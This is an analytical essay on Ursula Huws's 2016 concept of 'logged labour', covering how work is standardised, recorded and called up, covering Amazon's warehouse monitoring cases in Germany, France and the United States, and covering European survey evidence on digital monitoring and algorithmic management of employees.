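# Ursula Huws's "logged labour" and the digital management of work

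## What Huws argued in 2016

In 2016 the political economist Ursula Huws introduced the term "logged labour" for work that employers or online platforms cut into standard units and record continuously, and that people get by staying connected. An online platform here is any website or app that people use to offer, assign, record or pay for work, so a supermarket's shift app counts as well as Uber. Drivers and freelancers who live from one app job to the next are the obvious case, but Huws argued that the same model was also taking hold in offices, public services and permanent jobs. Most of the interest in the idea, and most of the doubt about it, concerns this broader claim.

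By 2016 Huws had studied computers and work for about four decades. In the 1970s she published research on telework (paid work that people do remotely over telecommunications links) and what it meant for women's jobs. In the early 2000s she coined the word "cybertariat" for the working class that was forming around digital technology. This background comes from *Braverman and the Long Arc of Labor Process Theory* (2026), an interview that Steff Huì Cí Ling recorded with Huws in June 2024.

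The Braverman of the title is Harry Braverman, an American trade unionist and Marxist whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) described how managers gain control of work by taking its planning away from the people who do it. *Defending Marx and Braverman* summarises his thesis as the claim that capitalism tends to degrade both work and workers. Others read the growth of white-collar jobs as a sign of rising skill. Huws told Ling that Braverman's book made office workers visible as workers, at a time when most of them were women. She said it also led her to see new technology as part of a longer process of turning activities into things for sale.

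The name "logged labour" plays on three meanings of "logged". In *Logged In*, a *Jacobin* essay from January 2016, Huws described labour as "triply logged": chopped into standardised units, connected online, and recorded for later analysis. In the academic version, *Logged labour*, published that spring, Huws (2016) compared chopping up tasks with the way "trees are logged in a lumber yard".

The third sense, being logged on, is looser than the other two. In the spring article's opening summary, it means that a worker must connect to an online platform to get work, as an Uber driver does. By the end of the article, it means being connected to the internet and ready to be summoned. In the *Jacobin* essay, an employee on a forty-hour contract who checks email at all hours seems to qualify. More jobs count as logged labour under the broader meanings, so it matters which one Huws has in mind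 when she says that the model has reached permanent jobs.

### The standard job and its decline

Huws compares the new model with what she calls the "normative model", the standard form of employment in the decades after the Second World War. Jobs were full-time and permanent, and occupations had clear boundaries. Workers were "at work" when they were on the employer's premises during their contracted hours. Social insurance covered sickness and unemployment and provided a pension. A man's wage was supposed to support a wife and children, and much of the housework and childcare was unpaid.

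In her account, employers had reasons to strike this bargain between 1945 and 1973. Labour was scarce, they wanted to keep communism at bay, and manufacturers that still operated mostly within one country needed people who knew their particular machines. Many workers never had such a job. The economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore argued in 1971 that secure "primary" jobs in large firms and public administration existed only because a "secondary" market of casual, insecure jobs supported them. Women entering the workforce mostly worked part-time. Huws acknowledges all this, but thinks the model mattered because legislators built labour law and social insurance around it and workers came to expect it.

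After the oil crisis of 1973 the balance of power shifted towards employers. Profits were under pressure, and firms moved factories to countries with cheaper labour. Industrial regions had to attract multinationals with tax breaks and grants. Computers very quickly destroyed the bargaining power of some groups, notably print workers and skilled machine-tool operators, who had learned their trades in long apprenticeships.

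Huws dates the next break to around 1990, when the end of the Cold War and the opening of economies such as China, India and Brazil produced something like a global market for labour. International quality standards and skills certificates multiplied, the World Wide Web arrived, and companies began to send office work abroad, as they had already done with manufacturing. In her view, this offshoring mainly affected workers in rich countries who kept their jobs, because they now knew that their work could be moved too. She does not think it removed very many jobs in those countries.

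Huws argues that the shake-up after the financial crisis of 2007–8 brought a tipping point, after which practices that had been confined to a minority became normal.

In the interview with Ling, Huws said that employers don't adopt new technology in earnest until they have a good reason, which tends to come after a big financial crisis, when they need to restructure. They start with the best-organised workers, who cost the most and resist the most. After 1973, employers introduced robots in car plants and digital processes in printing. Huws saw the changes in printing up close because she worked in publishing until 1978.

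The pattern is plausible, and 1973 is a good example of it, but the article has too little evidence to support the argument for 2007–8. A fair amount of what Huws lists under the heading "Trends since 2007" dates from before the crisis or spans it. The survey of firms in 12 European countries that had moved functions abroad covers 2001 to 2006. The estimate that outsourced public services made up 6% of British GDP also predates the crash, as she points out. A large set of case studies in 16 countries, which found work becoming more standardised, more intense and faster, ran from 2005 to 2009. Her figures on zero-hours contracts (which guarantee no minimum hours) and on online platforms are mostly later, but there is little from before 2007 to compare them with. This is all consistent with her claim that the trends were visible earlier and only converged after the crisis, but the date of the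 convergence rests largely on her judgement.

### Five fields of work

Huws compares five fields to show how far the model reaches: skilled jobs in private companies, public-sector jobs, the creative trades, low-paid services and the informal economy.

These kinds of work were at first very different. The first two belonged to the secure, primary labour market, but a public office with entrance examinations and fixed ranks was very different from a company that rewarded loyalty with a long career. Some creative workers had permanent posts, in newspapers and broadcasting for instance, but many moved from job to job, finding work by word of mouth. Supermarkets, warehouses and cafés had for decades used just-in-time work, calling people in at short notice as demand changed. Cleaners, gardeners and builders in the informal economy often took cash and agreed the price and timing directly with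 the customer.

In Huws's view, different kinds of workers are now all managed wholly or partly through online platforms. They have to stay logged on for most of their waking hours, and being at work comes to mean being logged on, wherever they are. Their dealings with managers and colleagues leave digital traces that can be used to monitor them. Because the tasks are standard, managers can compare workers and replace one with another, which makes workers compete. People have to pitch afresh, in a standard format, for each job, promotion or grant, and their past results count for less each time.

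The fields have reached this point from opposite directions. Office jobs have become less predictable, while cleaners who once took cash now have recorded payments, logged hours and customer ratings, but not much more security than before. Huws regards this as the paradox of the new model, in which work becomes more formal but also more precarious, meaning that workers can't count on the work or the income continuing. She doesn't describe the change as pure loss, because although standard formats hurt people who had spent years building up contacts and favours, they also let in people who never had any.

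### What kind of claim this is

The full title of the spring article is a question, "Logged labour: a new paradigm of work organisation?" Huws takes the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it for the framework of assumptions within which scientists pose and solve problems. For Kuhn, a paradigm shift is a change in how scientists think. Huws recognises that the term is awkward to apply to labour markets, where a paradigm shift could mean a change in work itself or in how researchers look at it.

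She means both, and argues that nobody can fully separate them. Social scientists describe the labour market, governments base policy on those descriptions, employers and workers adapt to the policy, and the labour market changes. The standard employment model went through this cycle. Once lawmakers had adopted it, researchers classified all other work as "atypical" or "non-standard", and the exceptions could multiply without many people questioning the model.

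This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test. Researchers can measure a change in labour markets, but they can judge a proposal to look at those markets differently only by how useful it is. A defender of logged labour could fall back on the proposal whenever the data don't show the expected change. Huws admits to "a tension" between the two but doesn't discuss it further.

She is more candid about the other limits, saying that her examples are illustrative, that her periods may look too simple, and that she lacked the space to support every point. She describes the model as still forming, with some sectors in many countries barely touched by it, and she expects workers to resist it. She doesn't expect it to make all jobs alike. Divisions by gender, race, age, skill and class are likely to stay as deep as they were or get deeper, and the institutions she wants built would have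 to cope with that. Little of this caution appears in the *Jacobin* essay, where she wrote that logged labour "is becoming the new norm".

These divisions are also why she rejects the idea of a single "precariat", the new class of insecure workers that the economist Guy Standing described in a 2011 book. In *Logged In* she argues that insecurity is the normal condition of labour under capitalism, though strong organisation has sometimes held it off, and that sharing it doesn't make people a class any more than sharing hunger does. Open online markets also sharpen the differences between workers, because employers can specify exactly which skills they want and have people in distant countries bid against each other. In her example, such a market may be a catastrophe for a freelance graphic designer in New York or London but the chance of a lifetime for an arts graduate in Pakistan, so their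 interests differ.

In *Online, on call*, Huws, Spencer and Syrdal (2018) reject a two-way split between the precariat and a secure "salariat" and prefer to speak of degrees of regularity and precarity. That seems right, and it fits Huws's broader argument better than a class label would, because if logged labour reaches into permanent jobs, no clear line separates a new class from other workers.

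### The complaint that it is old

A sceptic could say that all this is scientific management with better equipment. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor was already breaking jobs into small motions, timing them with a stopwatch and moving the planning into the manager's office. Braverman wrote mainly about that programme, so the objection would come most naturally from labour process scholars, who study how employers control work and largely build on his ideas.

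In *Capitalism, Technology and Work*, Paul Thompson (2020) attacks claims of a "tipping point" in work made by advocates of a "post-work" politics. In *Post-Work Politics*, he names Paul Mason, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who by his account think that capitalism can no longer supply the jobs or the profitable businesses it needs. Huws's tipping point concerns how employers organise work, and she doesn't predict that work will run out. Thompson's case therefore doesn't refute hers, though readers who share his suspicion of announced turning points will probably distrust hers too.

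Upchurch and Moore are closer to the argument from continuity. They treat technology as a tool that capital uses both to compete and to suppress workers' autonomy, citing British dockers who stopped work in the 1970s over container shipping. On this view, employers use an app that times deliveries as they once used a stopwatch.

Huws would accept much of this. She told Ling that Braverman's book, by then fifty years old, still explains how technology and labour fit together, and she presents every strand of logged labour as older than 2007. Only the combination is left to be new. A car worker in 1960 might have had every movement timed, but might also have had a permanent job, a union and a pension. A docker hired by the day had no security, but nobody continuously recorded how he spent each minute. Huws describes people who are both measured and insecure, and she finds measurement spreading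 to surgeons and university professors, whose work had mostly not been timed before. That is a real difference, but a woman sewing shirts at home for piece rates a century ago would have recognised much of it, and the term "new paradigm" overstates the novelty of combining existing practices.

### The survival of the standard job

The other objection, that most Europeans still have standard jobs, appears more damaging. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), 60% of the 219 million people at work in the EU in 2016 were employees with full-time permanent contracts. Another 13% had permanent part-time jobs, 12% had temporary ones, and 14% were self-employed.

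Huws and colleagues acknowledge that most employment was still standard, but say non-standard employment was "growing rapidly", from 23% of 25- to 39-year-olds in 1995 to 32% in 2016. They cite a Commission working document of November 2017 for the projection that non-standard employment could become the majority of all employment by 2030 if trends continued.

The forecast now looks too high. The European Commission's impact assessment, published four months after that document, extended recent trends and projected a much smaller rise. Non-standard work would grow from 25% of employment in 2016 to 29% in 2030 and self-employment would stay roughly level, for a combined share of about 43%. The growth among younger workers since 1995 also hid a plateau. *Aspects of non-standard employment in Europe*, a 2017 study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that temporary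 contracts had risen a lot in earlier decades but slipped from 14.5% to 14.2% between 2006 and 2016.

Since then, the figures have moved away from the projection. The Council of the European Union puts temporary contracts at 12.8% of employees aged 15 to 64 in 2024, down from 14.1% two years earlier, and part-time work at a steady 17.8% of employment. If self-employment is still at its 2016 level of 14%, the three figures add up to less than 45%, and the true share must be lower because many people fall into two of the groups. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that part-time work peaked in 2014. A Eurostat series in Trading Economics' *Employees with a contract of limited duration (annual average)* (2026), on a different basis from the Council's, puts temporary work at 9.9% among people aged 20 to 64 in 2025, the lowest on record, down from a high of 12.9% in 2017. A non-standard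 majority by 2030 would now require an abrupt reversal of these trends.

The share of workers who are in temporary or part-time jobs involuntarily has also fallen, from a peak of 12.7% in 2015 to 8.8% in 2024, according to Eurofound's *Constrained flexibility* (2026). Huws published her article a year after the peak, and the trend she was extrapolating from has since reversed. About half of temporary workers would still rather have a permanent contract.

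Her best reply doesn't depend on the projection. Huws and colleagues argue that contractual status alone is "not a reliable indicator" of what has happened to work. A standard contract is supposed to come with a fixed working week, a clear boundary between work and the rest of life, and a job description that sets out what to do and when. An employer can drop all three without changing the contract. If a hospital kept every nurse on a permanent contract but sent out shifts by app, logged each task and expected answers to messages at midnight, the employment statistics would not change.

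The reply is good, but it narrows her claim. In 2016 Huws wrote of the "final dissolution" of the standard employment model, which included the permanent contract and the social insurance attached to it. The permanent contract has survived, and has recently become more common in Europe. A nurse who is logged in all three senses but can't easily be dismissed is in a different position from a courier whose app may stop offering work. The remaining claim concerns how employers organise and supervise work in jobs that look standard on paper. Counting contracts can't confirm or refute that, so researchers have to ask people how they are managed. Huws and her colleagues began doing so in 2016 with surveys in Britain, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

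## How work is divided, recorded and called up

The three senses of "logged" describe practices that depend on one another. Employers can time and compare tasks much more easily once the tasks are standard, and they can call people in at short notice once it hardly matters who turns up. Managers in turn use the data they collect on how people work to standardise the work further. The practices are easiest to follow in the order of division, recording and waiting, although Huws doesn't present the model as a sequence.

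### Standard tasks and service-level agreements

The clearest example of division in Huws's article is the outsourcing of public services. A hospital that employs its own cleaners can leave much of their work unwritten, because a nurse can ask someone to clean up a spill. Before a hospital can buy cleaning from a company, it has to describe the service precisely enough to tell whether the company is providing it. Managers therefore break the process into parts they can measure, such as how often someone washes each floor, and set a target for each. The targets go into a service-level agreement, a contract that fixes the performance the supplier must deliver.

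Once the description exists, a second company can bid for the same work, and the hospital can compare the bids line by line. A supervisor can judge two cleaners on the same measures, or give a new one a checklist instead of a week alongside a colleague. Managers can also hold in-house staff to such targets. Huws thinks this logic explains at least some of the performance monitoring of public-sector workers, from care assistants to senior managers, but admits that its effect is hard to separate from more general trends. British governments also set targets for schools and hospitals that stayed in public hands, so outsourcing is probably one cause among several.

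Workers often move with the contract. In 2012 the outsourcing company Capita had 35,800 workers in Britain who had transferred from public employment, almost twice the 18,840 it had hired directly. European rules formally protect transferred workers' conditions, but according to research that Huws cites, conditions and job security often get gradually worse, especially when a second or third contract replaces the original one.

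Standardisation covers skills as well as tasks. In spring 2011 about 2.3 million people held the Microsoft Certified Professional certificate, which let an employer hire any of them without knowing much about where they had trained. People who work across time zones may welcome being replaceable in this way, because a colleague can take over while they sleep, but it becomes a threat when the employer has no commitment to any particular person.

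Research and design are harder to divide because they involve false starts and sudden bursts of creativity. *Logged In* describes how companies therefore put such work into "a sort of black box", usually a temporary team that managers control from outside. The unit of work is a whole project, a much looser division than a timed cleaning task.

### Self-recording and the next target

Workers enter much of the data themselves. Office staff once left correspondence, diaries and expense claims to secretaries and clerks. Now they handle these through online systems, where they also log their hours and report their progress. The employer saves a clerk's wages because each of the other workers does a few minutes of clerical work. In *Logged In*, Huws treats this as unpaid labour, along with the time people spend booking tickets and submitting their own tax returns.

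I think "unpaid" needs some care here.

A person who books a train at home on a Sunday isn't paid for it. An employee who fills in a timesheet at three in the afternoon is being paid at the time, so the task is unpaid only if the rest of the workload stays the same and the employee has to make up the minutes later. That probably happens a lot, but the essay doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

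Each entry also leaves an audit trail. Managers can combine many people's entries to work out what a "normal" pattern of work looks like in an occupation, and then make it a target. Suppose a team of insurance clerks takes 20 minutes on average to deal with a claim, and the manager makes that the standard. The slower clerks speed up, perhaps by working through lunch, and the average falls to 18 minutes, which looks normal at the next review. Pieceworkers faced this problem long before computers, and many held back so that the boss wouldn't cut the rate. Continuous recording makes holding back harder to hide. The mechanism is believable, but *Logged In* presents it as something employers can do with the data and doesn't document a workplace where it happened.

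### Amazon's inactivity reports

Amazon's "inactivity reports" from Germany are an example of very detailed recording of work. Huws does not mention them in either of her 2016 texts, but in a lecture that the online magazine Public Seminar published in April 2015, the speaker translated one of the reports and used her term "densification of labor" to describe the practice.

Verdi, the German services union, had released the reports a month earlier during a long wage dispute with Amazon, and the newspaper *Die Welt* published a document. According to DW's *Amazon's 'inactivity protocols' under fire* (2015), one entry recorded a worker as inactive from 8:15 to 8:17. She had come back from the toilet with another employee and then had a conversation at a work station. In the report, Amazon treated such breaks as a violation of the contractual duty to work. The version in the lecture lists gaps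 of nine, two and one minutes. The two-minute gap also runs from 8:15 to 8:17, so both accounts probably draw on the same document.

The role of digital technology in these reports is less clear. Verdi and the speaker both blamed the scanners that warehouse workers carry. But according to the two-minute entry, a team lead and an area manager saw the worker, and the nine-minute entry also describes workers whom somebody saw standing between two shelves. Managers may have gone to look because a scanner had recorded no activity, or they may just have been watching. Amazon declined to comment on the document because it was unclear which plant it came from. Verdi believed that the practice was standard throughout the company. Amazon denied this and the union's other accusations. The speaker also said, without giving a source, that Amazon fired a Leipzig worker five minutes after a second lapse.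 The reports are good evidence that some supervisors wrote up two-minute pauses as breaches of contract, but weak evidence that the pauses were recorded automatically.

Later evidence about the scanners is much better. *The Amazon machine*, a late 2022 investigation by Lenz, Sachse and colleagues for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, describes a Leipzig warehouse where a scanner sounds an alarm after five minutes without movement and starts a countdown. Amazon confirmed the countdown and said that workers could take whatever time they needed if they logged out first, so even a trip to the toilet requires an entry in the log.

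In France, Amazon used each scan to calculate figures on every warehouse employee's quality, productivity and inactivity, and used them in weekly appraisals, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL objected to indicators that recorded interruptions as short as one minute. It also objected to one that flagged a possible error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, so not every measure pushed people to work faster. CNIL fined Amazon €32 million. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million, the trade news site PPC Land reported. The court accepted the disputed indicators but ruled that Amazon had no good reason to keep all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days.

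It is harder to establish whether such records turn into targets. Amazon told Lenz and colleagues that it sets no individual speed or production targets. It does consider average team performance in its planning, and it needs individual data to calculate the average. Even without official targets, workers can feel pressure to work faster. One Leipzig worker said he often ran his routes when he was on a fixed-term contract, because good figures might get him another one.

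The closest match to Huws's moving norm comes from the United States. Amazon required managers to question the warehouse worker with the most "time off task" about each gap, including toilet visits and wrong turns, according to documents from a labour dispute summarised in Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*. Under this rule, someone has to be questioned however hard everyone works.

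Employers can use the same data to move parcels and to judge people. The data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony (LfD Niedersachsen) had banned Amazon's warehouse in Winsen from continuously collecting minute-by-minute performance data. A court in Hanover lifted the ban in February 2023, according to the authority's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023). The judges did so mainly because the data served to steer logistics. Yet Amazon had also cited personnel decisions, training and feedback as reasons for collecting it, according to the authority's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*. The authority appealed, and the case was still open when it wrote that report.

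### Waiting for work

*Logged In* finds "little difference" between the situation of a pub employee on a zero-hours contract, who gets messages about shifts that may start very soon, and that of a TaskRabbit or Uber worker watching the phone for the next job. Both have to keep their phones at hand, and neither usually earns anything while waiting. Huws cites a British pub chain with 21,000 zero-hours workers and anecdotal reports of people walking two miles to cover a one-hour shift. Workers on these systems also have to report when they arrive and leave, so each shift or job they accept adds to the record of their work.

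An employee who refuses a call to work can lose the job. Huws writes that employers may regard refusal as a breach of contract, and that being unavailable is a sackable offence for many zero-hours workers, but she offers little evidence of how often this happens. An employer who guarantees no hours can also simply stop offering shifts. A platform worker can usually decline a job without breaking a contract, but loses the fee and perhaps some future work. Huws points out in *Logged In* that this freedom is of little use to someone with no other income.

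Huws's comparison of zero-hours and platform work leaves out how workers' rights differ once they accept work. A British zero-hours employee has a right to the minimum wage for the shift and builds up paid holiday, while a self-employed platform worker has neither and bears the loss if a job takes longer than expected.

### Ratings and repeated pitching

On many platforms, customers do part of a supervisor's job by rating the work. Huws writes that workers typically can't challenge a rating, and in *Logged In* she describes how one spiteful customer can destroy a reputation built over years. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small computer tasks, workers must agree in advance that they may not be paid for work the client considers inadequate. Ettlinger (2017), in *Paradoxes, problems and potentialities of online work platforms*, adds that they can't discuss or negotiate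 the decision, and that they give up the rights to what they have produced.

Huws's claim that people are now only as good as their last job can be true even though ratings record the results of earlier jobs. A high score may get a designer onto a shortlist, but the other people on it also have high scores, and having many satisfied clients doesn't entitle the designer to the next commission. A low score can keep the designer off the shortlist.

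Employees with permanent contracts face something similar when their work comes as a series of projects, because other people could take their place on the next team. Huws uses this to explain why workers in some industries accept extremely long hours and unpaid overtime as deadlines approach. In *Logged In* she writes that life inside the corporation increasingly resembles life outside it. This overstates the similarity a little, because a permanent engineer who isn't picked for a project still draws a salary, at least for a while, though one who has missed two or three projects in a row has reason to worry.

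### More formal and less secure

Cleaning platforms give each task a set description and an estimated time. This is part of the formal side of Huws's paradox, and it may make the insecurity worse. A customer who has a description, a price and a rating doesn't need to know the cleaner, and can easily book a different one next time. The cleaner also has less room to negotiate the price, choose the hours or agree on extra work directly with the customer.

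Huws acknowledges some gains. Traceable payments make it possible to collect tax and may make dealings fairer. *Logged In* attributes this argument to defenders of platforms and doesn't dispute it. Standard formats also benefit outsiders, including people whom the old networks shut out because of their gender, ethnicity or disability. Huws cites research on freelancers in India as evidence.

Pay is not one of the three senses of "logged". A civil servant on a fixed salary could have standard tasks, a detailed activity record and constant phone notifications, and still earn the same every month. On platforms, however, pay often depends on the record. Ettlinger notes that most online work platforms pay by the task and set a time limit. Platforms for household services often withhold payment if the customer reports that the work wasn't done correctly.

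Unpaid waiting and jobs that overrun can lower a worker's hourly rate. In an invented example, a platform offers £24 for a cleaning job and allows two hours for it, which comes to £12 an hour. The flat is dirtier than the customer admitted, so the cleaner takes two and a half hours and earns £9.60 an hour. The cleaner had also spent half an hour logged on, waiting for an offer, which brings the rate down to £8 an hour over the full three hours.

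The app logs the cleaner's arrival and departure two and a half hours apart, but the price covers only the two hours the platform allowed. The extra half-hour is unpaid and may look like slowness. The half-hour in the café doesn't count as work at all, even though the platform can see that the cleaner was logged on. If other cleaners usually finish in an hour and three-quarters, the platform might shorten the allowance to match and offer £21, still at £12 an hour. The cleaner would then earn £7 for each of the same three hours.

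## How many workers are managed this way

Huws claims that logged labour extends far beyond gig platforms, and in early 2016 she and her colleagues set out to collect figures relevant to that claim. The polling company Ipsos MORI added their questions to its regular surveys and put them to 8,690 adults in the UK, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The answers let the researchers compare people who did crowdwork with people who didn't. Huws uses "crowdwork" to mean paid work that people get from clients through an online platform, whether they do it online or in person.

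Among people who did crowdwork at least once a week, 69–75% used an app or website to log their work, for instance by reporting where they were or when they started and finished, and 61–74% learned through an app that work was available. Among people who did no crowdwork, 8–24% logged their work this way and 8–15% were notified of work by an app. The share of this group who did at least one of these was 10% in Germany, 16% in the UK, 19% in the Netherlands and 28% in Sweden. Work email at home was far more common, reaching 61% of Dutch workers who did no crowdwork.

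Huws and colleagues conclude that for every crowdworker who uses such apps, two or three other people use them too, depending on the country. Their totals don't quite support this. In the UK they estimate 7 million app users, of whom 2.5 million were crowdworkers, or 1.8 other users for each crowdworker. The ratio is about 2.2 in the Netherlands and 2.75 in Sweden. But in Germany 4.3 million of the 7 million app users were crowdworkers, so the ratio is only 0.6. The totals are rounded, but rounding can't explain a German ratio so far below two. Across the four countries together, the ratio is about 1.2.

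Even these ratios are hard to interpret, because most crowdworkers had other income, often from an ordinary job, and the published figures don't show which job they used the app for. Some of Germany's 4.3 million may have been logging their hours for a regular employer, which would support Huws's argument.

The survey covers two of Huws's three senses of "logged". The questions about email at home, text messages and app notices measure whether workers are connected, and those about logging apps measure whether work is recorded. None of the questions that Huws and colleagues analyse measures whether work is chopped into standard units. The measures are also loose, because an office worker who fills in an electronic timesheet counts as logging work, and someone who answers an email from the sofa may be doing so by choice.

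One round of questions also can't show growth, although Huws and colleagues describe these practices as "increasingly prevalent". Their evidence for growth is indirect. The odds of using either app were 57% higher for workers under 40 than for older ones, after allowing for country, gender and crowdwork, and the researchers expect use to rise as these younger workers age. They may be right, but young people also do a lot of shift work in shops and restaurants, and many of them will stop using the app when they leave the job.

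### Why counts of platform workers differ

In the 2016 surveys, 9–12% of adults had done crowdwork at some point, and 5–6% did it at least weekly. It was the main source of income for about one person in 40. The UK figure was 9%, although Huws and Simon Joyce had first reported 11%. The later paper doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is that the results were weighted to allow for people who aren't online, who presumably find less work online. If the 11% described only people who were online, weighting would lower it.

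Both figures differ much more from the results of other methods than from each other. According to Eurofound, representative surveys consistently find that platform work makes up 2–5% of employment in the EU, about the same as temporary agency work. A 2022 Eurostat pilot survey found that 3% of people aged 15 to 64 had done platform work in the previous 12 months.

Part of the gap comes from how the question was worded. Someone who tried crowdwork in 2014 and then stopped has "ever" done it but hasn't done any in the past year. The wording can't explain the whole gap, because weekly crowdworkers would be counted either way, and in 2016 they alone made up at least 5% of adults in each country. When the European Commission's researchers asked in 2024–25 about any platform income in the past year, they found 3.2% in Germany, 4.3% in the Netherlands and 1.8% in Sweden. Few people who study platform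 work think it shrank by that much in between, though it could have.

The more serious problem is probably the use of online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, write that such panels tended to overestimate marginal or occasional platform work. They have some authority on this because the Commission's own early surveys used the same method and had the same fault. People who answer online surveys, often for a small reward, are more likely than the general population to do other small paid jobs online, and weighting the sample by age, gender and region does not correct for this.

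Correcting the error strengthens Huws's wider argument. In the 2016 survey, about 68% of German crowdworkers used one of the apps, as did 10% of everyone else. If those rates held but only 3.2% of German workers were crowdworkers, a group of 100 workers would include about two crowdworkers who used an app and nearly ten other people who did, a ratio of more than four to one. This calculation mixes two surveys taken almost a decade apart, and the 10% may be too high if panel members are unusually fond of apps. Still, if there are fewer gig workers, a larger share of logged workers must be outside gig work.

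### The Commission's surveys

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have since directly studied digital management in ordinary jobs. They define digital monitoring as collecting data about workers and their work through digital devices. They define algorithmic management as using software, with or without AI, to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning or evaluating work. They call the spread of both into ordinary jobs the platformisation of work.

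An exploratory survey in 2022–23 covered only Germany and Spain, where the Joint Research Centre had interviewers visit randomly selected households, 3,000 in Germany and 4,000 in Spain. The centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that in Germany a digital device assigned shifts or working time to about 10% of workers, and 4% followed automated instructions. In Spain the figures were about 20% and 11%.

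The full survey, AIM-WORK, ran from October 2024 to January 2025. Interviewers dialled random mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries and spoke to 70,316 people of working age. Random dialling avoids the problem with online panels, and the survey provides the best evidence so far on how widely Huws's model has spread. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report the main results, which are for employees.

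Employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of employees and the comings and goings of 36%, for example with swipe cards. Closer monitoring is less common. Some 14% say that cameras monitor their activities, and 14% say that their employer tracks their internet use. Monitoring of calls and emails is reported by 12%, and of keystrokes, screens or documents by 11%. Workers can't report monitoring they don't know about, and only about half of those who reported any said that their employer had told them about it, so the true figures may well be higher.

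Software assigns shifts or working hours to 24% of employees and tasks to 21%. It gives 10% instructions they must follow and sets the pace of work for 5%. A leaderboard or dashboard ranks 12% against their colleagues, and 13% automatically receive points, stars or prizes for their performance. A low score could automatically cancel a shift for 7%. Customer ratings, which are important on gig platforms, help decide who gets work for only 4% of employees.

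The use of automated scheduling has probably grown since the earlier survey, but the size of the increase can't be established from these surveys. The reported figure rose from 10% to 23% in Germany and from 20% to 32% in Spain within about two years. Between the surveys, however, the researchers switched from home visits to telephone calls and reworded some of the questions. The share of workers who said they used no digital tools fell from around a third to 8%, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues attribute most of that fall to the wording. The changes in method may also explain part of the rise in scheduling.

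AIM-WORK measures the recording of work far better than the 2016 survey did. Its questions on automated tasks, instructions and pace also come closer to measuring the division of work, though software can hand out tasks that nobody has standardised. It is weaker on the remaining sense of "logged", being connected. Workers said whether a device allocated their shifts, but the questions on digital management didn't cover whether they had to stay reachable in the evening or how much notice they got, so a nurse whose rota appears in an app six weeks ahead gives the same answer as a barista called in an hour before opening.

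### From 2% to 71%

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sort the practices into four types to see how they combine. Physical monitoring covers cameras, location sensors and vehicle tracking. Activity monitoring covers computers, calls, internet use and social media. Algorithmic direction covers automated shifts, tasks, instructions and pace, and algorithmic evaluation covers rankings, rewards and the use of ratings. The researchers then divide employees into six groups.

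| Group | Practices | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | None | 6% |
| Not platformised | Digital tools, but at most one practice | 33% |
| Partly platformised | More than one practice, but none of the combinations below | 42% |
| Informational platformisation | Activity monitoring with algorithmic evaluation | 9% |
| Physical platformisation | Physical monitoring with algorithmic direction | 7% |
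| Full platformisation | All four types | 2% |

The report defines the 42% group in two ways. Under one definition, its members experience at least one form of monitoring and at least one form of algorithmic management, but the detailed breakdown rules this out. Only about 17% of employees combine two types without belonging to one of the three stronger groups, so most of the 42% must be under several practices of a single type, such as automated shifts plus automated tasks. The report also describes the 33% as free of monitoring and algorithmic management, but only 23% of employees use digital tools and experience none of the four types.

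The number of workers managed this way depends heavily on the definition used. About 71% of employees experience at least one of the four types, 18% belong to one of the three stronger groups, and 2% experience all four types at once. The 18% figure seems the most useful for Huws's purposes, since her argument is about practices that work together. However, it is not a count of logged labour, because the classification leaves out the most literal kind of logging, the monitoring of hours and of entry and exit. These practices are excluded because they are too common to distinguish between workers.

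Only 2.7% of platformised workers are also platform (gig) workers. This strongly supports Huws's view that researchers who study only gig platforms miss most of the workers who are managed digitally.

The figures by occupation fit Huws's account less well. Machine operators and drivers are the most platformised, followed by clerks. Employers track the vehicles of 60% of lorry drivers. Activity monitoring is common in public administration, as Huws would expect, and also in finance and professional services. But cleaners and labourers are among the workers least managed by software, and domestic work scores low on nearly every measure. Huws emphasised cleaners whose informal jobs had moved onto platforms. Such cleaners exist, but the survey would miss many of them because its questions on monitoring concern people's main jobs, and most platform workers do platform work on the side.

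Algorithmic management is most intense for employees who use a phone or tablet at work but no computer. On average they report 1.6 of the eight automated practices, compared with just under one for all employees. Their jobs are managed like app-based delivery work, even if they have ordinary contracts.

The self-employed are more likely than employees to be at either extreme. Some 56% are not platformised at all, against 33% of employees, while 4.4% are fully platformised, about twice the share among employees. Some may choose to use the software to organise their own work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suspect that others depend on a client who manages them much as an employer would.

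Rates vary widely between countries. Software assigns tasks to 40% of employees in Poland and 35% in Finland, but to 7% in Bulgaria and Greece. About half of employees in Romania, Malta and Bulgaria report cameras that monitor their activities, but hardly any in Germany and Austria do. In many Central and Eastern European countries, 5–10% of workers are fully platformised, several times the EU average. In the Nordic countries, automated scheduling and task allocation are common, but other forms of digital management are not.

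### Stress, autonomy and job quality

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also compared working conditions across the groups, adjusting for country, industry, occupation, age, sex, pay, length of service, union presence, firm size and country of birth. Fully platformised employees reported 0.30 standard deviations less autonomy and 0.18 standard deviations more stress than those who weren't platformised. A worker at the median for autonomy would drop to about the 38th percentile, and one at the median for stress would rise to about the 57th. These differences are noticeable but not enormous, and the whole model explains only 3–4% of the variation in either outcome.

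Physical platformisation was associated with smaller differences in the same direction. For informational platformisation, which is typical of offices, the differences in stress and autonomy were too small to distinguish from chance, though these workers had less say over their hours. Digital monitoring of office workers seems to affect them less than taking orders from a device affects people doing physical work.

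Fully platformised workers earned much less than other workers in a simple comparison, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared people in similar jobs. This kind of management is more common in low-paid jobs, but there is no sign here that it lowers pay.

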